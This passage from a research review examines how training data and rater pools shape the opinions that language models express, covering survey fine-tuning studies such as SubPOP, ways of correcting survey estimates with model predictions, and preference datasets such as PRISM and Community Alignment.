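The teachers' preference for certain numbers could explain some of this lean. On the sentence puzzles, two opposing teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they answered "1", and a student could have copied that. But students also picked up the lean from the general knowledge questions, which used letters, and from the mathematics problems, which had no answer options.

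The size of the effect may depend on how developers train the student. Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that hidden preferences transferred strongly through number sequences under that technique, but typically did not when all of the student's parameters could change.

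### Training on one part of the population

Real samples often leave out most kinds of people and are rarely a neat mix of two groups. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, tested whether a model's general knowledge could make up for these gaps. They used face-to-face interviews conducted after Germany's 2017 federal election. Each prompt described one respondent's age, education, income, religiosity, place of residence, political views and usual party, and the model had to predict that person's vote from eight possible outcomes, including not voting.

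The researchers fine-tuned small Llama models separately on data from students (6% of respondents), residents of the eastern state of Thuringia (5%), and unemployed people (2%). They tested every model on a random fifth of all respondents. For comparison, they trained standard statistical classifiers on the same data and prompted models that had not been fine-tuned, including GPT-4o, to make the same predictions.

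General knowledge helped most with the student sample. Fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters predicted the electorate's vote shares considerably better than the classifiers or the untrained models did. Non-voters were over-represented among the students, but the fine-tuned models didn't repeat that error in their predictions for the electorate. Logistic regression, one of the simple classifiers, misallocated about 30% of the votes.

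Much of this success depended on knowing which party a person usually identified with. Students and pensioners who identify with the Greens both tend to vote Green. A language model can learn that rule from students and apply it to parties few students support, because it can already match the party named in the description to the one on the ballot. A classifier has to learn the link between identification and vote for each party from examples. When the researchers removed party identification, the fine-tuned model predicted too many non-voters and too many votes for left-leaning parties, as the student sample would suggest.

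The benefit was smaller in Thuringia. The 8-billion-parameter Llama predicted individual votes better than the classifiers, but its overall vote shares were about as inaccurate as theirs. Llama and the classifiers all predicted too many votes for the conservative CDU/CSU and too few for the Greens, which reflected the makeup of the Thuringian sample. Any information Llama had about how Thuringia differs from the rest of Germany did not correct these errors.

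When the models were fine-tuned on unemployed people, their general knowledge didn't offset the skew. They predicted far too many non-voters and did no better than before training. GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey, did slightly better than everything else. However, this sample was also the smallest, at 2% of respondents. When Holtdirk and colleagues trained on random samples instead, fine-tuning only became worthwhile at about 5%, so a 2% sample might have failed even without any skew.

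Weighting didn't solve the problem for the classifiers. The researchers gave more weight to respondents who resembled the wider electorate, much as a pollster would. The share of misplaced votes fell only from 29.5% to 28.2% for logistic regression trained on students, and it rose from 34.9% to 40.7% for another classifier. Weighting can't make up for how few people in a sample of students resemble, for example, a retired churchgoer.

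Even the best models often scored below 0.6 on a measure of individual accuracy where 1 is perfect. The study also covers only one election, whose results are widely available online. The untrained models' large errors suggest that they weren't just recalling those results, but Holtdirk and colleagues can't rule out that exposure to them helped. Survey researchers may do better to use most of their human answers to correct a model's estimates instead of training it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found that model-generated answers alone had a bias of 24% to 86%, and that a correction based on human answers brought it below 5%.

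A skewed sample did less damage here than in the mixture experiment, partly because the models had a different task. Holtdirk's models received a description of each voter, so they could answer differently for a student and a pensioner. Liu's models received no description, so the mix alone determined which side they took. A chatbot giving its default answer is in the same position as Liu's models. What it has learned about how pensioners vote does little to counter a skewed mix unless someone tells it to answer for one.

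### What a test on a commercial model would need

The models in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues mixed only two groups at a time and reduced each group to its most common answer, so their data left out disagreement within groups. Both main experiments scored the model's choice from a fixed list. None of these experiments shows how much the makeup of a rater pool affects a leading chatbot.

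To test that, researchers would need a copy of the model from before post-training and the developer's actual post-training data and methods. Outsiders seldom have these. Of the three model families Ceron and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 came with both its post-training data and copies saved at intermediate stages.

Developers can isolate one stage of training in their own large models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training and trained them on the company's own example answers. On several safety tests, the results were very similar to those of the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team didn't test political or social opinions or vary the data. If the same holds for opinions, the example answers would be the first thing to vary.

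The test would then compare versions of the model that differ only in who supplied the answers and preferences. These people should be real raters doing ordinary rating work, because a dataset made entirely of survey questions would exaggerate the effect. As in any test of default answers, each trained model should answer each new question many times in free-form text.

Realistic changes to a rater pool would also be much smaller than Liu's jump from 0% to 100%. Suppose 60% of young raters and 50% of raters over 65 prefer one answer. Replacing half of an all-young pool with raters over 65 would lower support from 60% to 55%. If training reached its theoretical optimum at beta = 0.1, with both answers equally likely at the start, the model's probability of giving that answer rather than the other would fall from 98% to 88%.

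A change of 10 points would matter to users, but one run of each version might not be enough to detect it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their training on the same data with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, depending on the model and method. At the top of that range, two runs on identical data could easily differ by 10 points. Researchers would then need about five runs of each version to distinguish a real 10-point effect from chance, and each run would repeat a commercial model's post-training.

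## Does training on survey answers by group correct the skew?

The prompts in the mixture experiment didn't indicate whose opinion to give. In the SubPOP dataset, each question is paired with a named group, so researchers can train a model to predict how that group's answers divide among the options. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training brought predictions closer to the real answers of every group included in it. This improvement applies to predictions about a named group, while the complaint about chatbots is mostly about how they answer when nobody names one.

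### Learning a whole distribution

One of the prompts says that the respondent lives in the American South, then asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The model gives each lettered option a probability, and training moves these probabilities towards the weighted answers of real Southerners. For one question and one group, the penalty is the KL divergence:

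loss = the sum, over all options, of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the share of the group that chose an option, and q is the model's probability for that option. Training lowers the average loss over all group-question pairs. The table uses the earlier example of a group that split 60%, 30% and 10% between more, the same and less public spending.

| Model's answers (more, the same, less) | Loss | Alignment score |
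|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.21 | 0.850 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.96 | 0.765 |
| 65%, 34.9%, 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.926 |

The model in the last row almost leaves out "less", a view that a tenth of the group holds. It has the best alignment score of the three inaccurate models, but a higher loss than the model that swaps the two largest shares. If it gave "less" zero probability, the loss would be infinite. This kind of training is therefore well suited to restoring missing views, if the survey listed them as options.

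Training on only each group's most common answer doesn't show a model how the group's answers are distributed. Suh and colleagues compared this approach with training on whole distributions, using Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the groups' real answers, where lower is better. The distance was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers and 0.106 after training on whole distributions.

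Training on individual people's answers may not be enough either. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models on interviews and survey records. The trained models predicted a person's stance with 55% to 57% accuracy, compared with 40% to 45% for the original models with examples in the prompt. The distance between the models' answer distributions and those of real groups hardly changed, falling from 0.302 to 0.297 for one model and rising slightly for the other two. The group test had only 36 cases, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of an improvement comparable to the gain in accuracy.

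### What SubPOP improved

SubPOP contains 3,362 questions, of which 3,229 come from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel and 133 from the General Social Survey. It covers 22 groups, including regions, income bands, parties and religions, which gives about 70,000 group-question pairs. The researchers trained four base models on the Pew questions only, then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from other Pew waves and on the General Social Survey questions, which a different organisation wrote and asked.

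| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew questions, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Pew questions, after training | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, after training | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46% on the Pew questions, although the averages in the table give 32% to 40%. On the General Social Survey, the averages give 34% to 42%. Guessing evenly across the options would score 0.178 on the Pew questions, so Llama-2-7B was barely better than guessing before training and clearly better afterwards. Its chat version improved more, from 0.308 to 0.109, because before training it had been putting nearly all its probability on single options.

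The trained models were still about three times as far from the groups' answers as a random resample of the same respondents would be. These models are also old, and current ones may have less to gain from this training. On a different set of 59 Pew questions, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.089 of the real answers just by stating percentages.

The improvement extended to groups absent from the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, but training on it lowered Llama-2-7B's distance from 0.185 to 0.096 for people under 30 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for people over 65.

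Some of this could have come from the model learning to spread answers realistically, whatever the group. To check, the researchers compared the model's prediction for one group with the real answers of others. They had trained it on two of six education levels. Its predictions for one level matched neighbouring levels better than distant ones, as real people's answers do, while the untrained model did not show this pattern. So the group's name was affecting the answers in roughly the right way. The researchers didn't compare the model with da Silva and colleagues' harder baseline, which gives every group the average answer of all the groups.

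More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. The researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as SubPOP to reach a distance of 0.07. At Pew's rate of about 20 surveys a year, asking enough questions would take more than 60 years.

### Did the gaps between groups close?

Suh and colleagues describe the gains as balanced. For each group, they measured how much training reduced the error above sampling noise, and for Llama-2-7B the reduction ranged from 38% to 54%. They attribute the balance to giving every group the same number of training examples, whatever its share of the population. But if every group's error halves, the gaps between groups also halve, and the worst-fitted group is still the worst fitted.

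The detailed results are also less even for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, whose improvement by the same calculation ranged from about 24% for Hindus to 57% for people with incomes under $30,000. The table shows the model's distances on the Pew questions, alongside the distance that resampling alone would produce.

| Group | Before training | After training | Resampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
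| Democrats | 0.118 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| Republicans | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.019 |
| College graduates | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| Less than high school | 0.151 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.019 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.021 |
| Hindus | 0.181 | 0.157 | 0.079 |
| Muslims | 0.171 | 0.144 | 0.089 |

Training shrank the gaps by party and education by about three quarters. The model fitted poorer people's answers slightly better than richer people's both before and after, so there was no bias towards richer people to correct.

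The party result is less convincing on the General Social Survey. The gap narrowed for two of the four models. For Mistral-7B it widened from 0.007 to 0.024, and Llama-2-7B went from fitting Republicans better to fitting Democrats better. After training, all four models fitted Democrats slightly better than Republicans on both surveys, by 0.006 to 0.025.

Training on SubPOP reduced Llama-2-7B's error for both the youngest and oldest adults. The error was already higher for the oldest and fell less for them, so the gap between the two groups nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019.

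For small religious groups, much of the remaining error may come from the survey's small samples. Muslims were 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew waves. In a poll of 2,500, that is about 18 people, with a margin of error of 23 points. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that narrower categories would leave even fewer people to compare a model with. But broad categories can group people who have little in common. That is probably why, of all the groups missing from the training data, the trained model improved least for people whose race Pew recorded as "other".

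Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tried to estimate survey results more accurately from small samples. They first tested whether, when researchers already have some answers to a question, SubPOP-style training improves on the sample it learns from. The raw sample's average distance from the full survey was 0.135, on a different scale from SubPOP's. The three trained models' distances ranged from 0.119 to 0.139, and one model was less accurate than the sample itself.

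The paper's own method, which scored between 0.103 and 0.113, also learns how answers shift when one trait changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside. It pools that shift across people with many combinations of other traits. This gives steadier estimates for small groups, but it assumes that living in a city shifts religious and non-religious people's answers in the same way. The method is therefore likely to average out views that are distinctive to a particular combination of traits.

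### How answers go together

A viewpoint is often a combination of answers, and a model can get each question right separately but miss the combination. Suppose that in each of two towns, half the residents want more public spending and half want less immigration.

| | Want both | Only more spending | Only less immigration | Want neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
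| Second town | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model that answers each question separately | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model's answers are perfectly accurate on each question taken separately, but they misrepresent both towns. For the first town, the model produces two kinds of resident who don't exist and only half the actual number who want both policies.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* used the World Values Survey to compare OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups, with a similar model that was only told which group to imitate. The fine-tuned models matched the survey's answers to single questions better for eight of the ten groups. The paper also tested whether answers to different questions rose and fell together across groups as they do in the survey. On a scale where 1 is the survey's own pattern and 0 is no relationship, the fine-tuned models scored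 0.090 and the prompted model 0.158. Two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999 against each other.

OpinionGPT was trained on Reddit rather than survey answers, so its failure doesn't show whether SubPOP works. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) ran a closer test in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*. They trained models on one survey question at a time, much as SubPOP does, then compared the results with complete questionnaires. One measure was Cronbach's alpha, which summarises how consistently people answer related questions and has a maximum of 1. On unfamiliar questions about values from the European Social Survey, their Qwen model's alpha was off by 0.363 on average, compared with a difference of 0.007 between two random samples of real respondents.

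Training on each person's answers in sequence reduced the error to 0.084 but made the predictions for single questions less accurate. The researchers therefore trained two models, one to predict the shares for each question and another to write complete questionnaires. They then weighted the questionnaires until the totals matched the first model's predictions, a procedure called raking that pollsters use on real respondents. The error fell to 0.078 with no loss of accuracy on single questions. Training on just 1,000 respondents was enough to cut the error from 0.406 to 0.066. The method needs each person's full set of answers, but SubPOP records only group totals.

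Models can also overstate the correlations between answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated people were more consistent than real ones. It also cites a finding that a Gaussian copula, an ordinary statistical model, matches the best simulated respondents. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a copula reproduces both the share of each answer and the correlations between answers. But it has to be fitted to human answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a language model for new questions.

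### Correcting a survey instead of replacing it

A biased prediction can still be useful if researchers measure its bias. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) combine a survey, a much larger file that records people's traits but not their opinions, and a model that predicts opinions from traits.

corrected estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

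Suppose a model predicts 60% support for a policy across the large file and 62% among the survey's respondents, but only 55% of those respondents support it. The model overestimates support by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%. The survey alone would have given 55%, partly because it happened to include slightly too many likely supporters.

The formula works even with a bad model, but a bad model adds little precision. If predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a survey of n people becomes about as precise as one of n / (1 − R²). An R² of 0.10 therefore improves precision about as much as interviewing 11% more people.

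Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 questions, 37 about opinions from the General Social Survey and 46 about health from another national survey, with the American Community Survey as the large file. Statistical models trained on earlier waves helped as much as 7.5% more interviews would have on the opinion questions, and 12.2% more on the health questions. The gain from the best language models, from a set that included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was equivalent to less than 3% more interviews on both. In the General Social Survey's sample of 3,544, 3% is about 100 interviews.

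Language models did better where there were few earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health nearly as accurately as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents. A new question has no answers from earlier surveys, so a language model may be the only predictor available.

The method does little for the groups that surveys reach least. For the 150-person group in the earlier weighting example, a gain of 3% would reduce the margin of error from 8.0 points to 7.9. Corrections based on very few people are also unstable, and a model can predict well overall but badly for a small group. The method also doesn't fix nonresponse. If the people who refuse to answer hold different views from those who answer, the survey's measurement of the model's bias is also wrong.

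### Does the default answer change?

None of these results shows that training on group-labelled survey answers changes a model's answers when the prompt doesn't name a group. Every SubPOP training prompt names one, and so do the tests. A model could learn exactly how Republicans and Democrats differ and still give the same default answer as before.

There is good evidence, from training that differs from SubPOP's, that a model can get much better at representing a view on request without becoming much more likely to express it unprompted. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models began to favour that side by default and gradually lost the ability to answer for the other side on request. The researchers then took versions of Llama 3.1 that could almost never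 do this and trained them to recognise which of two answers expressed a given view. Their success at answering for either side rose to over 90% on new questions, while their default largely stayed the same.

For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40 sources of varied human answers and other data, trained models on some and tested them on others. The models learned to use information in the prompt, such as a person's previous answers. On World Values Survey questions, the training made one model's probabilities more realistic but raised its accuracy at predicting individuals only from 42.1% to 42.6%. Like SubPOP, the study is mainly evidence about prediction.

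Training on survey answers can change a model's default answers if the prompts don't name a group, as in the mixture experiment. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, had models rate statements about values such as security and achievement, then trained them to give one value a low rating. On average, this also shifted the models' judgements of real personal disputes posted on Reddit in the expected direction, but lowering the rating for conformity didn't have that effect in any of the three models. The researchers made up the low ratings, so the study shows that survey-style training can affect other answers, but not that it can make them representative.

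Training on surveys alone may also make a model worse at other things. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that models trained only on the World Values Survey adapted poorly to different cultures and lost factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of everyday social norms worked better.

Developers can change the default more directly by setting a target for it. Dierking and colleagues' method lets a developer specify how often each side of an issue should appear across a model's free-text replies, and penalises the model for departing from those shares. In two small trials, the replies moved closer to the target while the model still learned a different preference from its rewards. The target could come from a survey, but the developer would have to decide which population it should represent. For example, if a model predicts 20% support for rent control among landlords and 70% among everyone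 else, its overall estimate matches the city's 65% only if someone weights landlords as a tenth of the population.

In the missing experiment, researchers would ask a chat model contested questions in ordinary conversation, without naming a group, before and after training it on SubPOP. They should also train a second copy on the same questions with the group labels shuffled. If both copies' default answers changed in the same way, the change would have come from practice at answering surveys, not from learning what each group thinks.

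## Do better-designed preference datasets widen the range of views?

SubPOP changes what a model predicts about a named group. Preference data affects the answers a chatbot gives to everybody, so researchers have also tried to improve how developers collect it. They have recorded who the raters are, balanced the raters to match a population, and widened the choice of responses that raters see. Widening the choice is the cheapest of the three and has the best evidence so far. None of the studies shows that a finished chatbot expresses a wider range of views by default.

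### Recording who the raters are

OpenAI published a few facts about InstructGPT's contractors, but outsiders can't link those facts to particular judgements. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a code to link each rating to the rater's profile. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023.

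Participants first answered questions about their background and values and about how AI should behave. Because no fixed list suits every country, they described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different descriptions of ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the top-scoring model. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers gave participants no instructions about what makes a reply good.

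They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. For the United States and Britain, they used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran separate studies by country, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers wouldn't fill all the places.

| | InstructGPT raters who replied | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | 1,500 |
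| Aged 65 and over | 0% | 7.1% |
| No university degree | 10.5% | 40.8% |
| White | 31.6% | 64.6% |
| From the United States or Britain | 17% | 48% |

PRISM reached many more older people and people with less education, but its participants were more Western. Half had no religion, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. Every African worker who passed the screening lived in South Africa, and 94% of the participants born in the Middle East came from Israel. Because the study required fluent English, 99% of the text is in English.

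The census-matched samples had gaps too. Kirk and colleagues tried to correct them by discarding people from over-represented groups, which left 243 British and 230 American participants. Some groups were still about 7 percentage points off. Under-represented groups needed more people, and the researchers had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. Discarding participants also left fewer people to cover traits the researchers hadn't matched, such as politics and income.

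### What the records revealed

People with different backgrounds raised somewhat different subjects. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between people's traits and the topics they discussed, controlling for the type of conversation. Of the links tested, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. A narrow group of raters can therefore leave some subjects out of the data, as well as favour one side of others.

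Despite these differences, the people asking were at least as mixed as a random draw would be in 84% of the clusters of similar prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who was rating. One small Llama model fell seven places among people born in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among people born in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of regional preferences, since only 60 participants were born in Asia and the researchers found that even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

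A simulation gives better evidence that the choice of raters matters. Kirk and colleagues selected the model that a random group of participants had rated highest on average, then checked how everyone else had rated it. Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely than groups of 100 to favor a model that the wider sample rated poorly. In the American sample, using only men's ratings tended to give worse results for everyone else.

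Letting only White people choose, rather than a representative group, tended to raise the average rating for the whole American sample, but it lowered the average for people who weren't White. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the unrepresentative group had chosen better.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if all four were equally popular.

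### Drawing a balanced panel

With records like PRISM's, a developer can rebalance the raters after collecting the data. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, where a small, randomly selected group of the public discusses policy. A quota lottery draws such a group at random from volunteers, with limits on how many can come from each category.

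They aimed to match the adult population of the United States, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category could differ from its target by a tenth, so a group with a target of 20% could make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel they could draw within these limits had 145 members.

Many panels meet the quotas. The lottery gives each one a probability, set so that the lowest chance of selection for any rater is as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance in the same way, and so on. This protects people in scarce categories and gives raters with the same recorded traits the same chance.

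The quotas cover one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 even if all its older members were men.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. In the panel scheme, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' preferences. In the weighting scheme, they kept every rater and weighted each by their chance of being drawn. Both schemes average each rater's comparisons first, so a person who judged 200 pairs has no more influence than one who judged 20.

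### How the panel and the weights are related

Let L be one rater's average training loss, π that rater's chance of selection, and k the size of the panel. The two losses are

panel loss = (1 / k) × the sum of L over the panel's members

weighted loss = (1 / k) × the sum of π × L over all raters

A rater with a 25% chance of selection contributes to the panel loss in a quarter of draws, so their average contribution is 0.25 × L / k, exactly what they contribute to the weighted loss. Because this match holds for every rater, the panel loss averaged over all possible draws equals the weighted loss. The selection chances add up to k because every panel has k members.

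Suppose a pool contains eight young raters and two old ones, and the quotas require a panel of two young and two old.

| | Raters | Chance of selection | Share of the total weight | Prefer response A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 8 | 25% each | 50% | 75% |
| Old | 2 | 100% each | 50% | 0% |

In the full pool, 60% of raters prefer A, but weighting lowers this to 37.5%. Support for A in a single panel can be 50%, 25% or 0%, depending on which young raters the lottery draws, but the average over all draws is also 37.5%.

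The identity applies to the average loss, not to the trained model. A single panel can be unusual, and training on pooled rewards magnifies the majority's preferences, so a small difference between panels can become a large difference between models.

### What balancing achieved

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on PRISM's preferences. They tested the resulting models against 75 rules for AI systems that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers five times, in random order. The last column shows how often each model ranked above one trained on the full, unweighted pool; 50% means no difference.

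| | Raters | Comparisons used in training | Win rate over the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |
| Weighting | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |

The panel's advantage looks substantial, but better representation is unlikely to explain all of it. The panel and the weighting are both meant to match the same population, and weighting should do so with less noise. The weighted data is equivalent to at least 145 equally weighted raters by the usual formula for effective sample size. If better representation were the main cause, the weighted model should have done about as well as a model trained on a typical panel.

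Repetition could also explain the result. To give each model the same number of training steps, the researchers reused the smaller dataset, so the panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-pool model only twice. Stopping earlier did not change the ranking, but the panel's model had still been trained on each comparison about a dozen times. The model trained on PRISM's own American subset, which has 230 raters, came second, so the ranking of the trained models matches how often their data was repeated. The comparison lacks a model trained on 145 raters drawn from the pool without quotas, which would be a fairer control.

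The panel also matched Americans mainly in demographic traits. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American sample, and 27 came from the British one. A divorced Catholic in Manchester can fill an American quota for divorced people or Catholics without sharing American views on guns or health care.

The scoring is also weak because no people judged the answers. GPT-5.2's five rankings agreed closely, but they could all share the same errors. And because people voted on the rules, the test probably favours principles with wide support. It provides little evidence of whether the panel's model would express minority opinions.

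The 52.0% for weighting is only slightly above 50%, but the difference is probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Some of it may come from giving every rater equal weight regardless of how many pairs they judged, which the full-pool model didn't do. On this evidence, balancing an existing set of raters has at most a modest benefit.

### Preferences for responses that nobody offers

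Balancing the raters also can't help if every response they see expresses the same view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, religious raters have to choose on other grounds, perhaps length or kindness. A pool of only religious raters could then produce the same data as a pool of only secular ones.

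Kirk and colleagues recognised this limit in PRISM. Its 21 models came from many developers, but most had already been post-trained, so participants never saw some behaviour they might have preferred.

To find out how much is missing, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four replies. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to vary along a dimension of values, with one at each end and one balanced.

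The researchers focused on two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival reply, 0.5 for a balanced reply and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression reply, then averaged each person's scores.

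People's average scores spread widely around the middle in every country. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o scored the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular and self-expression corner, and only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models' scores leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

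The 41% figure is less solid than it seems because the main analysis excludes every choice of Llama's default reply. Americans chose that reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually resembled one of the other replies and so gave secular or self-expression values two chances to be chosen. But excluding it also hides how often people were satisfied with a model's default reply.

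Removing the default choices also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension. After the removal, an average American's score on a dimension is based on about three choices. Someone who picked three of the remaining replies at random would have a 37% chance of averaging a third or lower, and so looking fairly traditional. Some of the apparent disagreement between people could therefore be due to chance.

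### Asking for four different responses

The shortage of traditional replies doesn't depend on those scores. Developers usually produce candidate replies by sampling a model several times independently. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such replies contained at least one traditional reply for only 15% of requests, and at least one reply expressing survival values for 30%, averaged over the models.

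Drawing more replies is an inefficient remedy. If every reply had the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage from four replies would imply a chance of about 4% each. Reaching 60% coverage would then take 23 replies per request, far too many for a rater to read. The number would be higher if some requests almost never produce a traditional reply. Making the model's word choice more random didn't reliably help either.

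Instead, the researchers had a model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the model has given one kind of reply, it is less likely to give another of the same kind. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the researchers named neither in the prompt.

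They then tested whether the wider choice changes what a model can learn. They paired thousands of opening prompts from PRISM with three different sets of candidate replies. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers one value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often, according to the same judge, Llama 3.1 8B expressed the target value more strongly after training on example answers and then with DPO.

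| Target value | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, four diverse replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

With independent replies, even a perfectly consistent rater could barely move the model towards traditional values. Using 21 models instead of one helped much less than changing the prompt. The rater was the same in every column, so these results are good evidence that the choice of replies limits what a model can learn from preference data.

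Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate both halves of the result. They write that standard methods "fail" with independent replies, yet self-expression reached 68%. They also report improvements across every method, but when they put ten examples of a preference for survival values in the 8B model's prompt, without training it, diverse replies did worse (43%) than PRISM's original ones (49%).

The test also trained each model towards a single value, so it shows that diverse replies let a model learn either side of a disagreement, but not that the model would then present both.

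### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three diverse replies and one default reply. In later turns, all four replies were diverse.

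The dataset also has more comparisons per person than PRISM, with a median of 67 against 19. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies. PRISM has one rater per prompt, so it can't usually show whether a preference is widely shared. Ten raters still give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points for an even split. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, which may help separate disagreement about values from disagreement about style.

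Even Meta, where most of the researchers worked, had difficulty recruiting a balanced group. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. All raters needed some English to follow the instructions, which made less educated people harder to recruit outside the United States.

The researchers ran a second round to fill gaps, then selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. This did not improve the political balance. Among the American raters, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning, compared with 34% and 14% in the balanced American subset.

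Some subjects are also under-represented by design. When the researchers generated the shared prompts, they told the model to avoid politics, health and human rights. Raters could raise these subjects in their own conversations, but the shared prompts, which several people judged, are the best place to measure disagreement, and they leave out the most contested questions.

Diverse sampling has a more basic limit, because a model still writes the replies. It can bring out views that are in the model's training text but rarely appear in its replies, but it can't add views that the text lacks. *CommunityBench* (2026) avoids this by using comments that people wrote on Reddit. Its selection program picks comments that are relevant to a request but unlike those already chosen, and mixes popular comments with unpopular ones. However, the dataset still includes only the views of people who post on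 Reddit.

### Which problem each choice addresses

These design choices solve different problems, so one can't replace another.

| Design choice | Under-representation it addresses | Main cost | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record who the raters are | None directly, but it reveals absent groups | Time for a background survey | A profile linked to each rating |
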